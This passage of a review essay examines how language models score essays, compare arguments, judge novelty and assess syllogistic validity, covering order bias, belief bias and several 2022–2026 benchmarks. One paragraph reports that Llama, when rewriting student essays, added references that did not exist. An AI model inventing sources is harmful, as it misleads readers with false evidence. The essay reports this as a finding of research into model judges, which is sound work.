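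The researchers then compared prompting with fine-tuning. They gave GPT-5 the scoring guide, with and without solved examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model, on 70% of the essays, used 10% to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with five random splits. Llama gave the same level as the human scorer 60.4% of the time (alpha 0.61). GPT-5 did so 54.3% of the time without examples (alpha 0.49) and 53.2% of the time with them (alpha 0.54).

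The paper reports results by subskill only for Llama. In the table below, the constant baseline is the share of all 500 essays that received the most common level.

| Subskill | Constant baseline | Llama accuracy | Llama alpha | Human alpha in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesising multiple sources | 57.4% | 78.0% | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Evaluating evidence strength | 72.6% | 76.8% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
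| Using counterarguments | 46.2% | 47.1% | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Using facts and opinions | 34.4% | 48.7% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Drawing conclusions | 59.8% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Using logical fallacies | 46.0% | 50.3% | 0.41 | 0.79 |

Llama was far above the baseline on only two subskills. One of these, synthesising sources, depends largely on whether the essay cites any sources, since 57% of essays cited none. On evaluating evidence, Llama gave nearly every essay the most common level, so its accuracy was high but its alpha was very low. It was also weak on counterarguments and conclusions, where a program that ignored the essay would have been right almost as often.

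The overall alpha of 0.61 therefore overstates how closely Llama matches human scorers. Peczuh and colleagues had set 0.6 as their standard for human scorers and point out that Llama was the only model to reach it. But Llama reached 0.6 on only one of the six subskills, and its average across them was 0.44. Combining the subskills probably raised the overall figure because it gives a model credit for matching the usual scores, which are at the bottom of the scale for sources and in the middle for evidence.

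Fine-tuning teaches a model such patterns, while GPT-5 had only the guide and at most a few examples. The constant baseline averages 52.7% over the subskills, so GPT-5's accuracy was hardly above what someone could achieve by knowing how often the scorers used each level. Its alpha shows that it detected differences between essays, but it seems to have been poorly calibrated to how strict these particular scorers were.

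A further experiment supports this reading. When the researchers trained Llama on some skills and tested it on others, its accuracy fell to 45.7% and its alpha to 0.42, both below GPT-5's results without examples. So the small model had learned how these scorers judged these subskills, and little carried over to new ones. A model trained this way may still be good enough for a school that wants to apply a fixed scoring guide to thousands of essays.

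In most of the errors the researchers examined, the model was off by one level. For example, one essay on the American Electoral College combined facts about the voting system with complaints that it was unfair. The model gave more weight to the complaints and marked the essay one level too low for its use of fallacies. People also find it difficult to decide whether an essay contains more evidence than fallacies, and the human scorers had a list of fallacy types that the model did not have.

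### Order, length and style

The clearest error unrelated to the arguments' content is order bias, a tendency to prefer an argument because it comes first or second. In Ocampo and colleagues' data, workers chose "A" and "B" about equally often, so neither position held better arguments overall. But Mistral-22B chose "B" in about 90% of zero-shot comparisons, and Command-R-104B chose "A" in 72% to 80%. Llama-70B also favoured "A", though less strongly.

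Solved examples can change a model's bias without removing it. Without them, Mistral-7B called 81% of logical comparisons a tie. With them, it chose the second argument ("B") in 95% of logical comparisons and the first ("A") in 85% of rhetorical ones. Differences in argument quality are unlikely to explain such lopsided choices.

The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and accept a preference only if the model picks the same argument each time. If it picks whichever argument comes first both times, the result should count as a tie. *pairwiseLLM*, a software package for comparing pieces of writing with language models, includes a check of this kind. Ocampo and colleagues' majority vote over three runs does not serve the same purpose, because the runs used the same pairing each time and the vote cannot remove a bias that affects all three in the same way.

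Model judges tend to prefer longer texts, so Bamberger and colleagues included length in every analysis of what their judges rewarded. But a longer argument may deserve to win because it gives more detail or better reasons, the qualities that the workers behind UKPConvArg2 praised most often. A preference for length is a bias only when judges reward padding. To test for this, researchers need to vary length while keeping the reasons the same.

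Bamberger and colleagues also found that an argument's content and structure predict how model judges rate it. They generated 5,000 arguments per topic step by step, recording each step's subtopic and rhetorical form, such as giving an example. These records predicted how three model judges would rate new arguments, and the predictions were better when they took the order of the steps into account. The researchers then wrote new arguments that followed the most promising patterns. These arguments beat randomly composed ones of almost the same length in 78.7% of comparisons.

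The judges may still be right, because a good choice of points and a sensible order are real merits. But a writer who knew what the judges favoured could raise an argument's score without checking whether its claims were true. The human study covered only one topic and one judge, so it is unclear how far people share these preferences.

### What models change when they improve an argument

Asking a model to improve an argument is another way to find out what it treats as quality. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked six models to improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, then compared the originals with the rewrites on 57 measures. They dropped two from the analysis because the models' output was barely legible.

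The remaining models mostly edited the wording. They shortened the essays by 5% to 37% on average and lengthened the very short texts by about 40%. They used longer words and often merged sentences, but seldom added or deleted whole sentences. The larger models also made the texts harder to read, according to standard readability formulas. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the models cut "fluff" and made the texts more focused.

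The rewrites scored higher for persuasiveness and coherence in almost every case. Language models gave these scores, though, so the results may partly reflect a bias toward model-written text. Huber and Niklaus therefore also had two reviewers compare originals with rewrites by Llama 3.1 70B without knowing which was which. On average, the reviewers preferred the rewrite 79% of the time.

The two reviewers agreed with each other on only 65.8% of the texts. This is close to the 67% expected if each had chosen the rewrite at random 79% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). Both thought that rewriting usually helped, but there is no sign that they agreed on which texts it had failed to help.

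Huber and Niklaus read a sample of the rewrites closely and found that Llama had kept weak reasoning. One student had written that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. A good editor would have asked for an explanation or cut the claim, but Llama did neither. Where students had cited sources, it sometimes added references that did not exist. A judge who checked only the wording would probably prefer such a text to the original, despite the false evidence.

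## Can a model tell whether a conclusion is justified and new?

Judgements of an argument's overall quality depend on wording and taste as well as reasoning. In a narrower test, a model reads one premise and one conclusion, then decides whether the premise justifies the conclusion and whether the conclusion adds anything new. Heinisch and colleagues organised a competition on this in 2022, and Ryu and colleagues later used its novelty labels for the ArgsNovel task.

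### Why justification and novelty pull against each other

A conclusion is justified if the premise supports it through logic, common sense or world knowledge. It is novel if it contains something related to the premise but not stated there, so a conclusion on an unrelated subject does not count as novel.

A conclusion that copies the premise is justified but adds nothing, while anything a writer adds may lack support. Earlier work by some of the organisers found that conclusions written by language models are often justified or new but rarely both.

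Suppose the premise is "The town library closes at five on weekdays, and most adults in the town work until six." Four conclusions fill the four combinations:

| Conclusion | Justified | Novel | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| On weekdays, the library shuts before most adults finish work. | Yes | No | It restates the premise. |
| Opening the library later would let more working adults use it. | Yes | Yes | Common sense supports it, and the premise does not mention later opening. |
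| The library should charge adults a membership fee. | No | Yes | It is about the library and its users, but nothing in the premise supports a fee. |
| Wind farms spoil the view. | No | No | It has nothing to do with the premise. |

A program that only measured how similar the conclusion is to the premise could probably identify the first and last rows. The middle two are harder to tell apart because both combine familiar content with new content and differ only in their reasoning.

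### How the organisers built the data

The premises come from Debatepedia, a website that collected arguments on political questions. Annotators saw five to ten conclusions for each premise. Some were the original conclusions, some came from a language model, and some belonged to other arguments. Three annotators answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" to each question, and the majority answer became the label.

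There are 750 items for training, 202 for development (comparing versions of a system before the final test) and 520 for testing. No topic appears in both the training and test sets, so a system could not succeed just by learning which conclusions go with a particular debate.

Annotators agreed less often on novelty than on justification. About two-thirds of items have a unanimous label for justification, but only 41% of the test items have one for novelty. Three people labelling by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. An example on the competition's website, *Shared task on predicting validity and novelty of arguments*, shows how fine the distinction can be. The premise links dominion over animals to stewardship and argues that good stewards can still eat meat. The organisers count the conclusion "Dominion over animals can and should be used responsibly" as novel, but a reader could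 easily think the premise had already made that point.

A rough calculation shows how often a person would match the novelty labels, given this disagreement. If each annotator gives the more common answer 73% of the time, all three will agree on 41% of items (0.73³ + 0.27³), and the majority label will be the more common answer 82% of the time. A fourth annotator would then match the label on 65% of items (0.82 × 0.73 + 0.18 × 0.27), or slightly fewer if some items divide people more than others. A system that gets 65% of the labels right may therefore be doing about as well as a person.

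### How the leading systems worked

Six teams entered 13 systems. The main ranking used macro F1 over the four combinations, so a system got credit for an item only if both its answers were right. The table shows selected results, with macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Justification | Novelty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 for justification, fine-tuned RoBERTa for novelty | 74.6 | 61.8 | 45.2 |
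| Language inference with links from Wikidata (team AXiS@EdUni) | 69.8 | 62.4 | 43.3 |
| Commonsense graph from ConceptNet (team ACCEPT) | 59.2 | 70.0 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa for both | 65.0 | 61.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-3 for both | 74.6 | 46.1 | 35.3 |
| Random guessing | 49.5 | 49.8 | 24.5 |
| Organisers' baseline | 60.0 | 36.1 | 23.9 |

The winning entry, described in *Will It Blend?* (van der Meer, Reuver and colleagues, 2022), used a different model for each question. To judge whether a conclusion was justified, the team prompted GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, with the topic, the premise, the conclusion and four solved examples. They chose short examples that annotators had disagreed about.

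For novelty, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that classifies text. They started from a version trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then adjusted the model so that its internal representation of a premise was closer to that of a novel conclusion than to that of one that was not. Finally, they trained it to judge validity and novelty together.

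GPT-3's novelty answers hardly depended on whether the conclusion was novel. In van der Meer and colleagues' error analysis, it answered "novel" for 45 of the 226 novel conclusions (20%) and for 54 of the 294 others (18%). Disagreement among annotators does not explain this, because GPT-3 also got about half of the unanimous items wrong. RoBERTa correctly labelled 81 of the novel conclusions as novel and mislabelled only 29 of the others.

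Team ACCEPT got the best novelty score. It used ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts joined by relations such as "is a" and "is used for". Its program picked out concepts in the premise and the conclusion, searched the network for short paths between them, and kept the paths related to the argument. A simple classifier then judged whether the conclusion was justified and whether it was new, using 13 measurements of the resulting graph and a score for how similar the premise and conclusion were.

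Even the best joint score was low, partly because a system must judge both justification and novelty correctly on the same item. A system that is right about justification on 75% of items and about novelty on 67% gets both right on only about 50%, if its errors on the two are unrelated. Heinisch and colleagues combined the winners' justification answers with ACCEPT's novelty answers and reached a joint score of 53.3.

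They concluded that recognising novelty requires background knowledge and deeper inference, but the evidence for this is thin. When ACCEPT used the same kinds of information but predicted the two properties separately, its novelty score fell from 70.0 to 48.1, below random guessing. On 3% of items, the systems with external knowledge mostly succeeded while those built on language models alone consistently failed, but on another 2% the reverse was true.

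On 5% of the items, no system gave the correct answer. In one of these, the premise is that using unwanted calves for veal is more efficient and socially desirable than wasting the meat, and the conclusion is "Veal is more economical than wasting good meat". The conclusion is officially labelled neither justified nor novel, on the grounds that its wording makes no sense. But many readers would accept it as a clumsy summary of the premise, and a system could reasonably label it justified.

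A smaller contest had systems compare two conclusions for the same premise and say which was more justified and which was more novel, with ties allowed. Only two teams entered, and the best average score was 41.5. The other team's program never answered "tie", although that was the right answer on 43% of items for justification and 54% for novelty.

### Two traps in the scores

The organisers' baseline was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned separately for each question. Its novelty score of 36.1 is exactly the score for always answering "not novel". All 13 entries beat this baseline on novelty, but four did worse than random guessing.

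The other problem is that conclusions that are novel but not justified, like the library membership fee, are much rarer in the training set (18 of 750 items, or 2%) than in the test set (96 of 520, or 18%). They count for a quarter of the joint score, because macro F1 gives each of the four combinations equal weight. A system that never predicted this combination could score at most 75.

Novel conclusions of both kinds are also rare in training, at about 16% of items, compared with 43% in the test set. A model that always answers "not novel" is therefore right on more than 80% of the training items, so fine-tuning does little to teach it anything subtler. A system can then score low on the test because it learned the training set's frequencies, even if it could have learned to recognise novelty from more balanced examples.

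### Later attempts

The organisers tested this possibility at the same workshop. In *Data Augmentation for Improving the Prediction of Validity and Novelty*, Heinisch, Plenz and colleagues (2022) used a program to alter existing training items and create more of the rare combinations. For example, adding the conclusion to the premise makes the conclusion no longer novel, and inserting "not" into a justified conclusion usually makes it unjustified. The total number of training items stayed the same.

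The model trained on the unaltered data identified no novel conclusions. With balanced data and more weight on the more reliable items, the novelty score rose from 36.1 to 66.2 and the joint score from 23.2 to 38.3, but the justification score fell from 61.5 to 57.2. The model had no knowledge graph, yet its novelty score was close to ACCEPT's 70.0. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the unbalanced training data.

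The researchers also tested several versions of the model on the premise that year-round schools are not cost-effective unless they have far more students than a traditional school can hold. All the versions rejected an irrelevant conclusion about offshore drilling, but they also accepted that year-round schools are not cost-effective for large schools, which is nearly the opposite of what the premise implies. They seem to have responded to the topic but not to the word "unless".

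A year later, several of the organisers returned to knowledge graphs with a clearer idea of why the graphs should help. In *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks*, Plenz, Opitz and colleagues (2023) argue that a justified conclusion should have many connections to its premise, while a novel one should be far from it in the graph. In one of their examples, the graph links plastic surgery to looking better and looking better to happiness, which connects a premise about dissatisfaction with one's body to a conclusion in favour of surgery.

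Their system scored 70.7 for justification, 63.3 for novelty and 43.9 for both jointly, slightly below the 2022 winner's joint score. Removing the measurements of connection lowered the justification score by 4.0 points and the novelty score by only 0.6. Removing the measurements of distance lowered justification by 0.3 points and novelty by 3.7. This supports their explanation, although removing the text-based measurements lowered the joint score more than removing the whole graph did (20.7 points against 11.7).

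The 2026 results on ArgsNovel are no better. Ryu and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the task and got novelty scores of 52.0 and 53.1. When they first trained the models to reconstruct arguments, the scores rose to 52.5 and 53.4. Two instruction-tuned models scored 49.3 and 49.7 without extra training. Random guessing scores about 50, and the margin of error on 520 items is about four points, so none of these results is clearly above chance.

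These scores are also below the 61.8 that RoBERTa reached in 2022, though the comparison is rough because the data may be split differently. Results from models of this size are weak evidence about what today's frontier models can do.

### Judging whether a research idea is original

Novelty in ArgsNovel is relative to a single premise. "Mice are afraid of cats" is novel next to the premise "Jerry is a mouse", although it is common knowledge. The originality of a research idea is relative to everything already published, so reading the idea closely is not enough to judge it. Researchers have tested recent models on this harder question because many programs that generate research ideas use a language model to decide which are new.

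In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) took 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and converted the reviewers' ratings into a novelty score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). They gave seven models each idea with summaries of related work and asked for a score and reasons. GPT-5 did best, with a macro F1 of 17.2 out of 100. No model identified any of the 15 test ideas that had a score of 1.

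Schopf and Färber point out that the models' scores were usually close, with an average error of about one point. But always answering 3 would have done slightly better on their 277 test ideas, with an average error of 0.86 compared with 0.93 for the best models. Random guessing would have a macro F1 of about 18.5. The models' reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-5's reasons covered almost 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known, although they also included many points that the reviewers had not made. It seems to have found the relevant considerations but not given them the same weight as the reviewers did.

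Models do better when the ideas differ greatly in quality. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) took its novel ideas from accepted ICLR papers with top ratings whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers at the other extreme. Six models judged one idea at a time, and their macro F1 ranged from 60.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 80.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

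However, the judgements depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers also had the models compare ideas from the strong papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in a single attempt. In one prompt, they said that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When they removed this information and just asked which idea was novel, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, and its accuracy fell by 52.6 points to below 50%. The accuracy figures depend on the assumption that the generated ideas are less novel, which a computer science professor confirmed for all 30 pairs in a check. Even if that assumption is wrong, GPT-5.4 must have given at least one wrong verdict on every pair where it changed its answer.

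No prompt suited every model, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another. On single ideas from human papers, removing the definition of novelty from the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 10.3 points but lowered GPT-5.2's by 5.9.

Originality depends on what others have published, but giving the models related papers to read helped only some of them, by at most 16 points, and made others worse. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which a model's judgment changed from right to wrong after it received the papers. In one case, the model had agreed with the reviewers that an idea combining two concepts was novel. After reading papers that each presented one of the concepts, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients, although none of the papers had combined them.

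## Can a model judge logical form apart from what it believes?

Deductive validity depends only on an argument's form, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can still judge it, whereas whether a conclusion is justified or new depends partly on facts about the world. But people tend to accept an argument when they agree with its conclusion and reject it when they don't, which psychologists call belief bias. Language model researchers more often use the term "content effect" for any influence of subject matter on a judgement of form. A model's "beliefs" are the statements it treats as true after training.

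### Two syllogisms

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about how categories are related. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, include these two examples:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid because if all mammals walked, whales would have to walk too. Its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. The second argument is invalid, even though every sentence in it is true, because things other than flowers also need water. The same form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects.

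Someone who judged by belief alone would get both of the listed examples wrong. But they would correctly accept that robins have feathers because all birds do, and reject the argument about mice. A test made only of cases like these, where belief and logic give the same answer, could not separate logic from knowledge. Researchers therefore use both valid and invalid arguments, each with true and false conclusions. If the four kinds are equally common, judging by belief alone scores 50%. The content effect is how much accuracy falls when belief favors the wrong answer.

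### The first experiments on language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models the same newly written problems. An updated version covers Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, so the models wrote no intermediate steps.

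On the easiest task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", people and models usually chose the logical ending, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also believable. Their main error was accepting invalid arguments because the conclusions were believable. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted about 90% of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

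When nonsense words replaced the content of the arguments, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla strongly tended to call every argument valid, whatever its form, so the change did not reveal a hidden ability to reason.

The third task was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the player must choose which cards to turn over to test it. The answer is D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break the rule, but many people choose 3. People find the problem easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules, and they were generally more accurate than the human participants. Solved examples in the prompt improved accuracy slightly on these tasks but did not remove the content effects.

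### Answering at once and reasoning in steps

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tests ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 1,280 syllogisms. The syllogisms cover all 64 types, each with true and false conclusions, and use ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. The models judged validity first by answering immediately and then with chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

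| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, in steps | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Reported content effect (points) | 34.8 | 9.6 | 21.3 | 1.4 |

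When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, without reasoning in steps, a false conclusion lowered its accuracy on valid arguments by 39.1 points, and a true conclusion lowered its accuracy on invalid ones by 30.5. The content effect is the average of these two drops. Reasoning in steps significantly reduced the effect across the ten models and almost eliminated it in Qwen3-14B, which had been trained to write long chains of reasoning. This is good evidence that the steps themselves help, because each model was tested both with and without them.

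Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers. They computed a "validity" direction from the average difference between the lists for arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, and found a "truth" direction for statements it called true or false. The similarity between the two directions was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the "truth" direction to the model's lists could change its verdict on validity. Models whose two directions were more alike also had larger content effects. These models therefore seem to represent validity and truth in partly the same way.

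Writing out the reasoning steps does not always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes replies whose reasoning looks logical but ends up supporting whatever is believable. The experiment limited replies to 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have been too few for some models to reason carefully.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, made up of 40 originals and three variants of each, one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was less than 2 points for four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B, and was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, at 46.9 points. Telling the models to think step by step made no clear difference, but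 the same prompt asked for a one-word answer, so many of them may not have written out any steps.

The large gaps are misleading because the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 84 invalid syllogisms are in the group where belief and logic agree, and 58 of the 76 valid ones are in the group where they conflict. A program that always answered "invalid" would be right on 78% of the first group (64 / 82) and 26% of the second (20 / 78), so it would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points even though it never read the syllogisms.

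Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so its gap mostly reflects its tendency to reject arguments regardless of content. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, has a reported gap of 28.0 points. It accepted 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. A judge who ignored content but accepted arguments at the same rates would have a gap of about 30 points, so the result shows no sign of belief bias. Acceptance rates can also hide a bias. Gemma 3 27B accepted most arguments and has a gap of -13.7, but a judge who ignored content and accepted as many would have a gap of about -25, so Gemma probably does favour believable conclusions. The four best models made too few errors for their acceptance rates to affect the gap much.

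### The SemEval competition of 2026

SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing, included a task in early 2026 on separating content from formal reasoning. Systems judged whether syllogisms were valid, in English or in twelve languages, and in two of the four subtasks also had to pick out the relevant premises from a longer list. One training item has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises: roughly, not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, therefore all canines are mammals.

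At least nine of the 35 entries on the English validity-only leaderboard had perfect scores. Several of these systems left the final judgement to a program. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model and a set of text-matching rules to reduce each argument to its form, which a program then looked up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, did much the same with Gemini 3 Flash, which rewrote each argument in sentences like "All B are A". A model's beliefs cannot affect a table lookup, so these scores mainly show that the systems can translate a short argument into standard form.

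A system does not need broad reasoning ability to do well either. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a text classifier, much smaller than today's chatbots, trained on rule-generated syllogisms. It scored perfectly in two subtasks, including one in all twelve languages. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, reached 96.3% accuracy by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with placeholders instead of real-world terms. The competition shows that several methods can stop content from affecting how models judge syllogisms, but it provides less evidence about whether models do this unaided.

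Gemini 3 Flash judging the arguments directly is more informative on that point. It scored 98.4%, with a content effect of 2.1 points. To interpret the second figure, it helps to look at how the organisers calculated it. They averaged the absolute differences in accuracy between groups of items, so differences due to chance added up instead of cancelling out. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out the content effect to expect from a system with no bias at all:

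expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

Here, a is the system's accuracy and N is the number of items in each of the four groups. With 191 test items, N is about 48, and an unbiased system with Gemini's accuracy would have a content effect of about 2.0 on average, by chance. Gemini's result is therefore no evidence of bias. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four submissions had a content effect clearly larger than chance would produce.

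The ranking magnified such accidents, because it used this formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A perfect system scored 100, but one wrong answer out of 191 brought the score down to 57.7.

Gemini may have been right on one of the few items it was marked wrong on. The premises were that no bikes are cars and that all bikes are vehicles, and the conclusion was that some vehicles are bikes. Gemini called this valid, but the official answer was "invalid", and Muhamad and colleagues attribute Gemini's answer to the conclusion's plausibility. However, the competition followed Aristotle in assuming that the categories it mentions have members, and if there are bikes and all of them are vehicles, some vehicles must be bikes. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an item of the same form about birds and fish and call it logically valid, though not a proper syllogism because one term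 appears in all three sentences.

Smaller models still need an external tool to judge logical form well. Kartáč and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 500 training items. By itself, the model scored 84.2%, with a content effect of 14.7 points. When it only translated the arguments into formulas and a theorem prover judged their validity, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3 points.

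Belief bias on short syllogisms has shrunk a lot since 2022. The best models now show hardly any, while smaller models and models that must answer without reasoning first can still show a lot. The improvement comes from some mix of better training and more reasoning before answering. Only comparisons within a single model, such as those by Bertolazzi and colleagues, can separate the two.

### Questions generated from formal logic

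Syllogisms are easy to label because a short table covers every valid form. For longer problems, a program can generate formulas, use a solver to work out what follows from them, and then replace the symbols with sentences, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's vote. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method in *DivLogicEval* to produce 12,589 multiple-choice questions, and edited 900 of them by hand as a test set.

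Their program starts with up to eight symbols, each standing for a statement, and combines them using three rules:

| Statement in the passage | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| If A, then B | If not B, then not A |
| If A and B are not both true, then C | If not A, then C |
| If A or B, then C | If A, then C |

The program then lists single statements and "if" statements as possible answers, and the solver sorts them by whether they follow from the passage. Some questions ask for the one option that follows, and others ask for the one that does not. A third type removes a premise and asks which option would restore the argument. The program also filters out answers that follow from one statement alone.

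Next, the symbols become unrelated sentences from two collections of everyday English. This makes the passages bizarre, so common sense is of little use. One question has premises that amount to the following:

1. If a crowd is waiting at a bus terminal or Beck's first contribution appears on Monday, then James and Ella killed her.
2. James and Ella did not kill her.
3. Reaching this conclusion took intellectual courage.
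4. If James and Ella killing her and the need for courage are not both true, then a man is playing the saxophone in a temple-like setting.
5. Beck's first contribution will not appear on Monday.

The question asks which conclusion is least likely to be accurate. Statements 1 and 2 imply that no crowd is waiting, since a crowd would mean that James and Ella had killed her. Statement 2 also implies that the two conditions in statement 4 do not both hold, so the man is playing the saxophone. The least likely conclusion is therefore that people are waiting for the bus, and the other three follow from the passage. GPT-4 got this wrong because it read the crowd as a fact, although the passage mentions it only as a condition.

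The solver's answer is certain for the symbols but less certain for the English sentences. To vary the language, the program can express the same symbol in different words. In this question, it treats "a man doesn't play an instrument inside" as the denial of the saxophone sentence, though a man who isn't playing the saxophone might be playing the piano indoors. This error does no harm here, but similar errors could make other questions ambiguous.

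Chung and colleagues show each question four times with the options in rotated order. Besides ordinary accuracy, they report how often a model is right in all four orders, and a compromise they call PartialCircular:

PartialCircular = (c / 4) × (1 + Σ p(o) log₄ p(o))

In this formula, c is the number of correct answers in the four attempts, and p(o) is the share of attempts in which the model chose option o. If a model chooses the correct option twice and two other options once each, the sum is −0.75 and the score is 2/4 × 0.25 = 0.125. A model that chooses a different option each time scores 0, even though one of its answers is correct.

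| Model, without solved examples | Accuracy | Right in all four orders | PartialCircular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29.6% | 3.7% | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 14.6% | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.5% | 19.2% | 26.7 |
| o1-preview (40 questions) | 51.3% | 27.5% | 40.3 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and right in all four orders on about 0.4% of questions. Four computer science graduates who had passed a screening test in symbolic logic averaged 86.7% on 60 questions. The best model, an early reasoning model called o1-preview, reached 60.6% accuracy when given three solved examples. It answered only 40 questions, so its margin of error is about 15 points, but its lead is too large to be mainly luck.

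The prompt told models to answer without explanation. o1-preview could still reason before answering, but the others had to solve a multi-step problem without writing out the steps, so their scores are a poor guide to what they could do if allowed to reason first. The odd sentences were not the main obstacle. When GPT-4 received the questions in symbols, its accuracy rose only from 32.2% to 39.1%, far below the graduates' score on the English version.

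Generated problems can also test whether a model gives up a conclusion when new facts defeat it. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated conversations about invented things with names like "Kitylu", in which general rules hold unless an exception applies. After each new fact, the model judges whether a hypothesis holds, fails or remains undecided. GPT-5.1 answered 64.3% of these questions correctly in the easier conversations about default rules and 55.1% in the harder ones.

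Nearly all of the nine models did better when a new fact supported their current answer than when it required them to abandon that answer. Several gave responses that correctly described a new fact as weakening the hypothesis but kept the same conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It can't be ordinary belief bias, because the test uses invented words such as "Kitylu" and the models have no prior beliefs about what they name. But inertia could explain much of the result, since a model that ignored every new fact would keep its answer, which is correct only when the fact supports it.

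More reasoning may not make models more likely to look for contrary evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested 11 models on discovering hidden rules and found that thinking before answering raised their success rates, but not by reducing confirmation bias.

### When using background knowledge makes sense

Lampinen and colleagues point out that content effects are not always mistakes, since relying on content may help people reason quickly and accurately in familiar situations, and may help models predict text, most of which is believable. Models may also have copied human errors from their training data.

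Background knowledge can even settle whether an argument is valid. Anyone who knows that insects and mice need oxygen, and that mice are not insects, can tell that the argument about mice is invalid without studying its form. A surprising conclusion is also a good reason to recheck an argument. Readers also need background knowledge to fill in implicit premises, like the one about mice and cats in the Jerry example.

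But this defence covers only some uses of belief. A person who knows that whales don't walk should reject the premise that all mammals walk. Calling the argument invalid instead would misidentify the fault and leave the false premise unchallenged. A true conclusion is even weaker evidence about validity, because people can offer bad arguments for true claims. When a prompt asks only whether a conclusion follows, letting belief override logical form is an error, even if the habit may be useful elsewhere.

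A good reasoner therefore needs to know whether it is being asked about validity or plausibility. Poddar and colleagues asked models to judge the validity of 160 items. The best models' answers matched the items' believability labels about 52% of the time, and a perfect judge of validity would match them on 82 items (51%). The result doesn't measure how well the models judge plausibility, although Poddar and colleagues use it to argue that the best models are excellent at logic but poor at judging plausibility.

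### Short tests and long proofs

Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This statement about the limits of computation had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of ordinary numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent does not stay below any fixed power of the grid's size as the grid grows. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step against formal rules, regardless of how believable the step sounds.

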